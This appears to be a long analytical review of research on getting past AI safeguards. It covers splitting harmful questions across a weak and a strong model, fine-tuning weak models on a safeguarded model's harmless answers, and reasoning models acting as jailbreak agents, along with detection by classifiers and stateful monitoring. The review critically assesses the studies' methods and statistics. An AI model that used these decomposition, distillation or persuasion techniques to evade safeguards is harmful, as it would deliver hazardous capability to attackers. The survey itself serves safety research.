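Qwen2.5-7B scored between 27.6% and 33.2% when it split the questions and answered every part itself. This is the same as the second baseline used by Jones and colleagues, and it is the fairest comparison. Compared with a baseline of about 30%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's help raised the score by about 16 points, GPT-5's by about 20, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by about 52. However, Gemini answered most of these questions when asked directly, so the attacker had little need to split them.

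The attacker's score of 50.6% may also overstate how much it knows, because an attacker that knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to score about the same. The strong models' safeguards evidently blocked many of the supposedly harmless partial questions, since GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 42.0%.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether the gain came only from the extra computing used to answer many questions instead of one. On WMDP questions, which the strong model would answer directly, splitting lowered accuracy. Splitting therefore seems to help on BSD because it gets past refusals. The gain was smaller on the cybersecurity questions, which strong models refused less often.

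The gain also shrinks when the weak model is better, as it does with Anthropic's advisor tool. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, scored 73% on the biology questions both alone and with help from GPT-5. Help from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised Qwen3-235B's score to 85%. Qwen2.5-72B went from 68% to 78% with GPT-5. BSD's questions were too hard for the two weak models in the filter, but an attacker who could run Qwen3-235B would have done better with it alone than with Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5 together. GPT-5's safeguards made no difference to such an attacker on these questions.

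### Would a jailbreak do better?

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, designed to make a model answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. If jailbreaks are easy, an attacker has little reason to use a second model. Jones and colleagues concede that they made only weak attempts to jailbreak the Claude models, and that better attempts might have beaten their pairs of models on some tasks. They reply that an attacker with a fixed amount of skill may still be able to combine models even if jailbreaking becomes impractical or impossible, because the strong model answers only requests it is supposed to answer.

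Brown and colleagues' comparison supports the objection for most of the models they tested. The best jailbreak scored higher than splitting on four of the seven strong models, although the differences on the two Claude models are within the margin of error. Splitting scored higher on GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.

The scoring may have favoured splitting. When a strong model refuses a jailbreak, the attempt counts as wrong. After splitting, the weak model always gives an answer, so it gets about a quarter of the questions right by guessing. An attacker whose jailbreak fails could guess too. If every failed jailbreak had been a refusal, guessing would have raised the best jailbreak's score on o3 from 56.7% to about 67.5%, almost the same as splitting, and on GPT-4o to about 78%, higher than splitting. On GPT-5 the score would have risen from 18.7% to 39%, still well below splitting's 50.6%. These are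 upper limits, since some failures must have been wrong answers, but only GPT-5's result clearly favours splitting both with and without guessing.

The reply by Jones and colleagues would predict that one result. GPT-5 was the newest of the seven models and by far the hardest to jailbreak, but splitting still worked about half the time. But one model is weak evidence for a trend. The jailbreaks were also automated and limited to twelve calls to the strong model per question, and two of the four used the small Qwen2.5-7B to write the prompts. Skilled people with more time would probably do better.

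An attacker can also use both methods together. On a separate set of 126 easier questions, jailbreaking the partial questions that the strong model had refused raised success from 84% to 87%, or about four more questions.

### How easily a provider could notice

A jailbreak often looks strange, so a provider might notice it even if it fools the model. Brown and colleagues therefore tested how well a classifier could recognise jailbreaks and the parts of split questions. They measured this by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the parts of split questions. After training on examples of these attacks, it reached 0.89 and 0.76. Splitting was harder to detect both before and after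 training, so an attacker has a reason to prefer it even where a jailbreak gets more answers.

Brown and colleagues next tried stateful monitoring. The simplest version judges a user's most recent requests together, but an attacker can defeat it by sending enough harmless requests to push the harmful ones out of that set. The researchers instead kept each user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old, and had a model judge them as a group. AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller trained classifier. The judge apparently has to be quite capable to benefit much from the history.

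When harmful requests were rare, the approach's flags were correct much more often than those from single-request checks. With one harmful request in 100, and the threshold set to catch 90% of harmful cases, 13% of the flags based on the stored history were correct, compared with 1.5% of those from single-request checks. With one in 4,000, the figures were 17% and practically zero.

Still, more than four out of five flags were false alarms, so a provider could hardly ban people on this basis. (Brown and colleagues also list a "false positive rate", but their values are the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of innocent users who were flagged.) The test may have been unusually hard because the harmless requests came from WMDP and also dealt with hazardous topics, which most customers don't ask about. But attackers are probably much rarer among real customers than in the test, which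 would make a larger share of the flags wrong.

The defence also assumes that the provider can link all of a person's requests to one account. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) drops this assumption. Blocking an account would also come too late if the attacker had already trained the weak model on the strong model's answers, as Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues did in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026).

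### Tests on newer models

Three studies from the summer of 2026 used more recent models, though none fully repeats the 2024 experiment. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. A 14-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed turned each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral questions. Another model answered the questions, and the first model assembled the answers. Only the answering model changed between runs. Four AI judges then compared the final outputs in pairs and chose the one from each pair that would help an attacker more.

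In both model families tested, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, larger models tended to give more help. This is better evidence of a trend with model strength than the small differences between Haiku and Opus. The evidence is purely relative, though, so a model can win most of its comparisons even if none of the outputs would help anyone much. The main comparison also doesn't include the weak model working alone.

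Refusals also affected how much a model helped. DeepSeek-Chat refused 11% of the neutral questions outright, and the judges rated its help comparatively low. GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% outright and another 19% in part, but its answers were still among the more useful. A model that refuses part of a question may still provide enough in the rest of its reply to help the weak model.

Liao and colleagues also offer a theorem about why stronger models might give more away. Let R be the probability that k answers from the model combine into something forbidden. Let R* be the same probability for ideal answers, meaning those of a model that had learned everything in its training data perfectly. If Δ measures how far the model's answers are from the ideal ones on average (technically, the Kullback–Leibler divergence per answer), then

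|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2).

As models improve, Δ shrinks and R has to move closer to R*. With five answers and a Δ of 0.02, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.22. But R might approach R* from above, in which case better models would be safer, and Liao and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't prove that risk grows. The theorem probably doesn't restrict real models either. With five answers, the limit on the difference reaches 1 once Δ is 0.4, and any two probabilities differ by at most 1 anyway. Δ adds up over every word of an answer, so it would almost certainly exceed 0.4 for an answer of a paragraph or two.

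The researchers tested the idea on small models they had trained. They took 100 sets of instructions from the website WikiHow, broke them into separate facts, and put only the facts into the training text. The larger models gave the missing instructions a higher probability than the smaller ones did, but larger models predict nearly all text better. The comparison set was 100 other instructions whose facts were also in the training text, so we can't tell from it how much the facts contributed. Instructions whose facts were not in the training text would have made a more informative comparison.

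The other two studies involved no weak model and tested whether strong models do more harmful work when it arrives in pieces. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, gave nine models two harmful tasks that an expert had divided in advance. They counted a run as successful if it produced at least half of what the task required. The average success rate was 18.7% when a model got all the parts in one message, 26% when it got them one after another in one conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session. The effect differed greatly between models, and splitting made no meaningful difference for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two tasks are too few to say whether those two models are safer in general.

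In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built a larger test, DecompBench, with 253 harmful tasks for agents that use ordinary office and programming tools. They tested seven agents, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Six of them refused between 88% and 96% of the whole tasks but only 6% to 17% of the split ones. Their full success rate rose from at most 2.8% on whole tasks to between 43% and 68% on split ones. The seventh, an open-weight coding model, rarely refused even the whole tasks, and its success rate rose from 16% to 32% when they were split.

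As a control, Kothamasu and colleagues gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed. It refused none of them but also completed none, so removing refusals was not enough on its own. However, they didn't give the small model the split tasks, so we don't know how many it could have done without a strong agent.

GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues read the agents' records and attributed this to overthinking. The other studies found the opposite trend, and this result may not last. Across the seven agents, between 68% and 97% of failures on split tasks came from mistakes in carrying out the work rather than refusals, so agents that make fewer mistakes would complete more of these tasks even if their safeguards stayed the same.

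## Experiments in which a weak model is trained on a strong model's harmless answers

The weak models in Jones and colleagues' experiments needed a strong model's help with every new task. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested whether training a weak model on a strong model's harmless answers could improve it permanently. Jones also worked on this study. Four of its six researchers were at Anthropic, whose models supplied most of the answers.

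The researchers began with four open-weight models, in versions altered so that they never refuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strong model in most of the tests, answered harmless questions in fields related to chemical weapons. The researchers excluded anything that looked directly useful for making weapons and trained each weak model on about 5,000 of the answers. They then gave each weak model eight tasks about chemical weapons, which Anthropic had already used to test its own safeguards. The weak models did these tasks alone, so Claude never received a harmful request. A filter that blocked every harmful answer would still have let all the training data through.

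### Performance gap recovered

To measure uplift, the researchers compared three scores on the same task: the weak model's before training, the weak model's after training (the "fine-tuned" score), and the strong model's with its refusals bypassed. The performance gap recovered is

(fine-tuned − weak) / (strong − weak).

Suppose the weak model scores 2, the strong model 4.5, and the fine-tuned model 3. Training closed 1 point of the 2.5-point gap, so the performance gap recovered is 40%. It would be negative if training made the weak model worse, and above 100% if the fine-tuned model scored higher than the strong one.

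The ratio doesn't measure how dangerous any of the models are. Scores of 0.2 for the weak model, 0.7 for the strong model and 0.4 for the fine-tuned model also give 40%, although all three might be nearly useless. The ratio also becomes unstable when the strong model is barely better than the weak one. If the weak model scores 4.4 and the strong model 4.5, a fine-tuned score of 4.6 counts as 200%. Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore kept only the tasks on which the strong model's lead was more than four times its standard error, and averaged the results.

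### Checking the graders

These results depend on the scores, and long technical instructions are hard to grade. Earlier work at Anthropic used keyword rubrics, which count how many important technical terms an answer contains. Such a rubric would give full marks to a bread recipe that mentions yeast, kneading and the right oven temperature, even if the recipe put the dough in the oven before adding the yeast.

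Kaunismaa and colleagues developed an alternative, the "anchored comparison". A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares an answer with several reference answers on three or four intermediate goals of the task and gives it a score from 0 to 8, where 4 means the answer is about as good as the references. The references needn't be correct, because they only provide a fixed point for comparison.

The researchers checked both methods in three ways. First, chemical weapons experts looked at 120 pairs of answers to four of the tasks and chose the answer in each pair that was more likely to work. The anchored comparison agreed with the experts 88% of the time and the keyword rubrics 75%. Always choosing the longer answer would have agreed with them 72% of the time, so the rubrics were hardly better than measuring length.

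For the second check, GPT-4.1 planted realistic mistakes in good answers. The anchored comparison caught 50.9% of them and lowered the score, while the rubrics caught 10.5%. Nobody tested the instructions themselves. A high score is weak evidence that they would work, because even the anchored comparison missed about half the mistakes, and a single mistake can ruin a chemical procedure.

The third check compared published, expert-vetted procedures for harmless chemistry with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, one of the four weak models. In the anchored comparison, the procedures averaged 4.6, Claude's answers 2.6 and Llama's 0.8. Under the rubrics, Claude's answers scored highest, with 82% of the keywords, while the procedures and Llama's answers each had about 40%. The researchers had drawn the keywords from strong models' answers, so the rubrics seem to reward sounding like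 a strong model. This matters because a model trained on Claude's answers would probably learn to sound like Claude whether or not it learned any chemistry.

Length could mislead both graders. Llama's answers to one task were usually about 4,000 characters long and Claude's about 8,000. The researchers estimated that doubling the length of Llama's answers without improving their quality could have appeared to close 44% of the gap on that task, so they kept answers roughly the same length in every experiment but one.

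### What the training achieved

Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap as measured by the anchored comparison, the most of the four weak models. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, recovered 24.7%. The keyword rubrics gave 61.5% for Llama 3.3 70B, but the 38.8% figure is more credible given how the rubrics performed in the checks.

Two baselines tested whether Claude's answers caused the weak model's gains. In one, the weak model trained on answers it had written itself, and in the other, it trained on open chemistry textbooks. The amount of text was roughly similar in all three cases, but by the anchored comparison both baselines produced small gains or made the model worse. Extra training alone evidently didn't explain the result. The textbook baseline is less decisive because the books covered only high-school to undergraduate chemistry. A model trained on research journals, which anyone can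 get without Claude, might have learned more.

To see what the model had learned, the researchers also checked how often Llama's answers followed a correct overall route on four tasks. After training, this rose from 0% to 11% on one task, fell from 23% to 0% on another, and hardly changed on the other two. When the researchers supplied the correct route, the trained model generally used it as well as the untrained one or better. Much of the gain therefore probably came from working out details better, and less from knowing new facts.

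The table shows how the result for Llama 3.3 70B changed with the training data. The first two rows come from the main experiment, and the others come from a second set of experiments that collected data differently. All rows use the anchored comparison and measure the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Training data | Gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.8 |
| Harmless answers from Claude Opus 4 | 71.1 |
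| Harmless answers, closest field | 33.7 |
| Harmless answers, neighbouring field | 28.6 |
| Harmless answers, more distant fields | 7.4 to 16.9 |
| Openly harmful answers | 50.9 |

Answers from stronger models produced larger gains, which increased with each new release from Anthropic and from OpenAI. On one task, the Llama model trained on Opus 4's answers clearly outscored Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 71.1% figure is still a share of the gap up to the older model's score, so it doesn't mean that Llama came within 29% of Opus 4. In the invented example, suppose a newer strong model scores 6.5 and its answers raise the weak model from 2 to 3.8. The weak model has recovered 72% of the old gap, which ended at 4.5, but only 40% of the new one. A weak model can become more dangerous while staying just as far behind the newest strong model in proportion, and for public safety the added danger matters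 more.

More data also helped, with scores still rising at 10,000 examples on some tasks but levelling off after 500 on others. This was the only experiment that didn't control for answer length, so longer answers may account for part of the rise.

The weak results for distant fields are evidence against a simpler explanation of the main result, that Llama only learned to copy Claude's style. Claude's answers in those fields had much the same length and format as its answers in the closest field, so if style were the whole explanation, all of them should have helped about equally. Kaunismaa and colleagues find the weak results somewhat encouraging for defenders, since a provider might need to restrict only a narrow area of harmless knowledge. That restriction would make the model less useful to people who work in that area, a tradeoff also found in Glukhov and colleagues' theorem.

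### How much the safeguards still helped

Training on openly harmful answers recovered 50.9% of the gap, while training on a comparable set of harmless answers recovered 33.7%. The safeguards therefore cut the gain by about a third by limiting the training data to harmless answers.

The comparison with the harmful set may understate what safeguards achieve, because the researchers removed anything that mentioned the chemicals in the test tasks to keep the test fair. An attacker with an unguarded Claude wouldn't filter the data this way, or need to train a model at all. They could just ask Claude, which by definition recovers 100% of the gap. The 38.8% in the main experiment is a considerable reduction from that. However, the trained model would still work after the attacker lost access to Claude.

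Kaunismaa and colleagues argue that progress in strong models outweighs the protection from safeguards, because training Llama on harmless answers from Opus 4 (71.1%) helped it more than training it on harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (50.9%). The comparison shows that the danger can grow as strong models improve, even if the safeguards stay the same. However, the researchers didn't train Llama on harmful answers from Opus 4, which might have helped even more, so the comparison doesn't show that safeguards on Opus 4 accomplish little.

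The researchers also tried a much stricter safeguard, a demonstration system in which classifiers guard a Claude model. It had withstood thousands of hours of jailbreak attempts with few successes. The classifiers refused 99.92% of the harmless chemistry questions from the main experiment, which made the original approach unworkable. But the researchers still collected about 4,000 harmless answers from the system, and training on them recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for answers from an unguarded Claude model. The classifiers gave no measurable protection against training in this test, even though they made the system useless to many honest chemists.

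These figures all come from one field and from models that are now old. Current open-weight models are far more capable than Llama 3.3 70B, so they may gain less from any particular teacher, but the best teachers have also improved. When Kaunismaa and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they listed as an open question whether the method works in fields that depend more on knowledge, such as biology.

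### The dispute over Chinese companies

Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. In 2026, distillation became a subject of dispute between the United States and China because American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of doing it on a huge scale without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of extracting capabilities from American models.

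Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, went further in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they named those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. They alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' AI development. The skills they listed included coding, mathematics, legal work, creative writing and acting as an agent.

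The agencies listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. Either the dates or the list must be wrong, though this doesn't refute the general accusation.

Anthropic published larger figures the same month in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and more than 23 million to Moonshot. The company also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

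Alibaba's alleged total is about 30,000 times the number of examples in Kaunismaa and colleagues' main experiment. But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a model learned. For example, most of the more than 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Z.ai over ten days in June served to clean up material that the company had already collected.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a November Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They describe how distillation, or training one model on another's answers, had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use, much of it in the open. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model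 translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Government documents encouraged distillation but did not tell companies to distil American models.

The two governments had already discussed the issue in Chengdu in July. American officials warned that some of the activity could be intellectual property theft. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competing models.

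People also disagree about how much distillation has improved the Chinese models. One US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. To separate these causes, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American answers, much as Kaunismaa and colleagues did with their baselines, rather than count exchanges.

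### Why general gains are not evidence of dangerous ones

Even if distillation explained the whole improvement, the Chinese models might not have gained the abilities that American safeguards are meant to withhold. A model can become much better at contracts, web pages and customer service without becoming any better at chemical weapons. In Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiment, even training on answers from other scientific fields gave the weak model little of the relevant skill, and most of the skills on the agencies' list are further from chemistry than those fields were.

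American companies have mostly emphasised a different danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, warned in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that malicious actors could copy a model's core capabilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures". This is plausible, but users can remove an open-weight model's refusals anyway, so the most important question is whether the model has dangerous abilities at all.

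Anthropic reports that, in its own research, distilled models could help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the collected answers contained little about those subjects. It attributes this to the student model picking up general reasoning, which is useful for nearly every task. The company gave no figures and didn't describe its method, so readers can't tell how large the effect was. Another reason to want the data is that Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports restricting chip exports to China.

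The claim could still be right. In Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiment, even answers from distant fields produced some gain, with thousands of answers rather than millions, and they did not test whether the gain grows with more data. Cybersecurity is also much closer to ordinary programming than chemical weapons are to legal writing. The evidence from chemistry is therefore least reassuring about coding, the skill that Chinese developers allegedly sought most.

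In August 2026, AsiaOne published *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. The review found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems. This is evidence of who uses distillation and for what purpose, but it doesn't establish that the resulting systems can do anything the American models would have refused to help with.

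One of the accusations directly concerns a dangerous skill. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to distil cybersecurity abilities before releasing its GLM 5.3 model. It started with Claude Fable 5, but gave up on that model because the safeguards made the results worse. Its staff then switched to another American company's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. They chose these two models expressly because they judged their safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic didn't report how much better GLM 5.3 became at cyberattacks as a result.

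## Experiments in which one model persuades another to drop its refusals

In most of the experiments so far, the weak model used only answers that the strong model was willing to give. If a weak model could instead persuade a strong one to answer harmful requests, it would need much less ability, because the strong model would do the whole task. Two of the four jailbreaks that Brown and colleagues compared used this approach, with a small model writing the prompts.

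The best-known test of this idea is *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026), first released in August 2025. It used four reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate text before answering, to attack nine target models. For each conversation, an attacker received written instructions and one of 70 harmful requests, then talked with a target for ten turns without human help. The experiment produced 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies.

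Three other model instances scored every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant guidance so detailed that a layperson could follow it. As a control, the researchers put the 70 requests directly to each target. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most answers that scored 5, and it gave only three.

The attackers were less independent than the paper's title suggests, because some of their skill came from people. Hagendorff and colleagues had refined the instructions through extensive pretesting, and the attackers did not seem able to succeed when given only a brief order to jailbreak the target.

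### What the 97.14% counts

The study's headline success rate of 97.14% is the share of requests (68 of 70) for which at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced a top-scoring reply, not the share of conversations that succeeded. Each request had 360 chances (36 pairs with ten replies each). If every reply had an independent 1% chance of getting the top score, about 97.3% of the requests would succeed at least once (1 − 0.99³⁶⁰). Real replies aren't independent, but the example shows how a low success rate per reply can produce a very high pooled rate.

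The results for individual models vary much more. The table gives the number of requests with at least one top-scoring reply, and 95% confidence intervals from the 2025 preprint. It leaves out two targets, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 3.

| Model | Role | Requests (of 70) | Per cent | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker | 63 | 90.00 | 81–95 |
| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker | 61 | 87.14 | 77–93 |
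| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker | 50 | 71.43 | 60–81 |
| Qwen3 235B | Attacker | 9 | 12.86 | 7–23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Target | 63 | 90.00 | 81–95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Target | 50 | 71.43 | 60–81 |
| Qwen3 30B | Target | 50 | 71.43 | 60–81 |
| GPT-4o | Target | 43 | 61.43 | 50–72 |
| o4-mini | Target | 24 | 34.29 | 24–46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Target | 23 | 32.86 | 23–45 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target | 2 | 2.86 | 1–10 |

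These figures are pooled too. DeepSeek-V3's 90% means that at least one of the four attackers succeeded on 63 requests. The counts still give an upper limit on the share of successful conversations. A pair can't have succeeded on more requests than its attacker succeeded on, or its target complied with, across all pairings. Adding up the smaller of these two numbers for all 36 pairs gives at most 1,124 successful conversations, or 45%. The true share is probably lower, because reaching this limit would require the successes to overlap almost perfectly. The share of individual replies with the top score ranged from 2.31% for requests about drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime.

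The pooled rate is relevant to someone who can use every model and needs only one success, although that person could also choose DeepSeek-V3. Anthropic would care more about the 2.86% rate for its own model.

Pooling also makes comparisons between studies unreliable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise a study that compared the best of 392 replies under one method with a single reply under another. They also sent 160 plain requests, 50 times each, to Llama 2 7B, which was set to give unusually random replies. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that an earlier study had reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, though the two studies used different judges.

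Hagendorff and colleagues' control has a similar weakness. It made only one direct request per item to each target, while the four attackers together had 40 chances to succeed. Trying many rewordings of each direct request would have been a fairer control. Still, the gap between three and 63 successes on DeepSeek-V3 is so large that the conversations probably made a difference.

The researchers also argue that an attacker needs reasoning ability, but they base this on one non-reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3, which is too little evidence for a general claim. When they used it as the attacker on ten of the requests, only four of 900 replies got the top score. But the average score was 0.885, higher than the 0.55 that the reasoning model Qwen3 235B achieved on the full set.

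### How much depends on the judges

The three judges agreed well on roughly how harmful a reply was (average intraclass correlation 0.88, where 1 is perfect) but only moderately on its exact score (average Cohen's kappa 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Exact agreement matters more here, because a reply counts as a success only if it gets the top score. The judges' average scores closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 100 replies. But the researchers couldn't check whether all the harmful answers were correct, and Gemini 2.5 Flash served as attacker, target and judge.

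Other studies show that the choice of judge can greatly change a result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), one attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to a model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. For one target model, the researchers read the 50 replies that a scoring program had selected and found that 31 of them only translated the request.

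Even a fairly accurate judge can be misleading when successes are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. If α is 2%, TPR is 90% and FPR is 5%, the measured rate will be 6.7%, more than three times the true one.

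A real success may also be less useful than it seems if the jailbreak makes the model's answers worse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured this loss of performance for 28 jailbreaks and five models, and found that more capable models lost less on four of five tests. A successful attack on a strong model therefore tends to preserve more of the ability that the safeguards were supposed to withhold.

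### Attackers that refuse

The attacking model has its own safeguards, so it may refuse to take part. DeepSeek-R1 often withdrew from the conversation once it had succeeded, citing ethical or safety limits. Qwen3 235B sometimes misunderstood its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak, which partly explains its low score.

An attacker model's refusals can make a target look safer than it is. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) found that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. He therefore trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the attacker and ran 15 conversations between it and three newer models. The attack succeeded in four of them. The attacker still refused three times, always when the target was Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini faced no attack in those rounds.

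Safeguards on the attacking model can therefore prevent some attacks, but only if they stay in place. Anyone can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, as researchers did in two of the largest studies of whether a weaker model can persuade a stronger one to drop its refusals.

### Whether a weaker model can persuade a stronger one

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They removed the refusals from 22 open-weight attackers and used four automated attack methods on 50 harmful requests. A request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

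Better models were more successful attackers and, with a few exceptions, more resistant targets. Attack success was more closely related to scores in subjects such as psychology than to scores in science and engineering. For a given target, the researchers could predict success from the gap between the two models' exam scores. They converted each score p to logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and subtracted the target's value from the attacker's to get the gap, δ. Their median curve for the success rate S is

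logit(S) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62% on the exam. The curve predicts that it would succeed on 60% of requests against a target that scored 45%, 31% against a target with the same score, and 5% against a target that scored 85%. A weaker model can sometimes persuade a stronger one, but its chances fall quickly as the gap widens.

The same formula shows how a safeguard can weaken without anyone changing it. If a new open-weight attacker scored 75%, predicted success against the 85% target would rise from 5% to 13%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that providers retest their existing models whenever someone releases a much stronger open-weight model.

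The curve doesn't always hold, though. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their exam scores would predict, perhaps because their safety training was unusually strict. Llama 2, one of the model families involved, also tended to refuse harmless requests. The study covers only four attack methods, and a weak model trained specially for persuasion might do better than its exam score suggests.

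### Results on newer models

Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, found that the attacker's size made little difference within one model family. Each attacker had five turns to persuade the target to write an essay arguing against scientific or historical consensus, on topics from a flat earth to Holocaust denial. Against the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, a 4-billion-parameter version succeeded in 27% of conversations, and a second copy of the large model in 28%. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 40%, and a 7-billion-parameter model from an older generation in 10%.

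The Qwen attackers in this comparison succeeded only on creationism, a flat earth and climate denial, so their results provide little evidence about stricter refusals. They got no essays against vaccines, on racial differences in intelligence or on Holocaust denial, but they often refused to ask for these. The same Qwen model was the only judge, and it counted essays presented as fiction. When Opus 4.7 was the target in the study's main experiment, it wrote the essay in 17% of its first replies, so in some cases there was hardly any refusal to overcome.

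*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides stronger evidence about dangerous requests. Franco used open-weight Qwen models of 27 and 32 billion parameters, whose refusals had been removed, to attack three much stronger Claude models. The test covered 7,826 harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models confirmed it. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded with an adaptive method, which revises its messages after seeing the replies, and with a single reworded request.

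| Target | Adaptive method | Single reworded request | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.52 | 3.00 | 5.76 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.02 | 0.42 | 2.72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.75 | 7.63 | 8.19 |

A small open-weight model can still persuade a leading commercial one, though it usually fails. Fable 5.1 appears less resistant than Fable 5, but Franco used a newer attacker against it, so the difference may be due to the attacker rather than the target. The judges also disagreed widely, with one rating 20.0% of the replies they reviewed as harmful and another 66.5%.

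Franco's results are also relevant to Anthropic's arrangement for Fable 5, which passes risky requests to Opus 4.8. Cybersecurity was one of Opus 4.8's weakest areas, where 9.24% of attacks succeeded, while both Fable models almost never complied with requests about developing exploits. The fallback therefore sends some cyber requests to a model that is easier to persuade, and relies on that model being less able to help.

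More turns don't always help the attacker. In *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a test of medical safety, the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini's success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 31.8% on the first turn to 4.1% on the fourth. Against GPT-4.1-mini, its success rate reached 78.8% by the fourth turn.

### Classifiers and account bans

Most of these experiments measure how a model replies and leave out separate classifiers. Hagendorff and colleagues mentioned filtering answers with other models but didn't test it, because they expected it to be too slow and expensive. In Franco's adaptive attacks, Fable 5, which has classifiers, replied to only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got a reply, the success rates were almost the same, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Classifiers may account for some of the missing replies, but these figures don't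 distinguish attempts blocked by classifiers from those the model itself refused.

Hagendorff and colleagues tried a simpler defence, adding a fixed safety reminder to every message the target received. When DeepSeek-R1 attacked using ten of the requests, only five of 900 messages led to a top-scoring reply, and the average score fell from 1.844 to 0.855. They didn't measure whether the reminder also made the targets less helpful to honest users.

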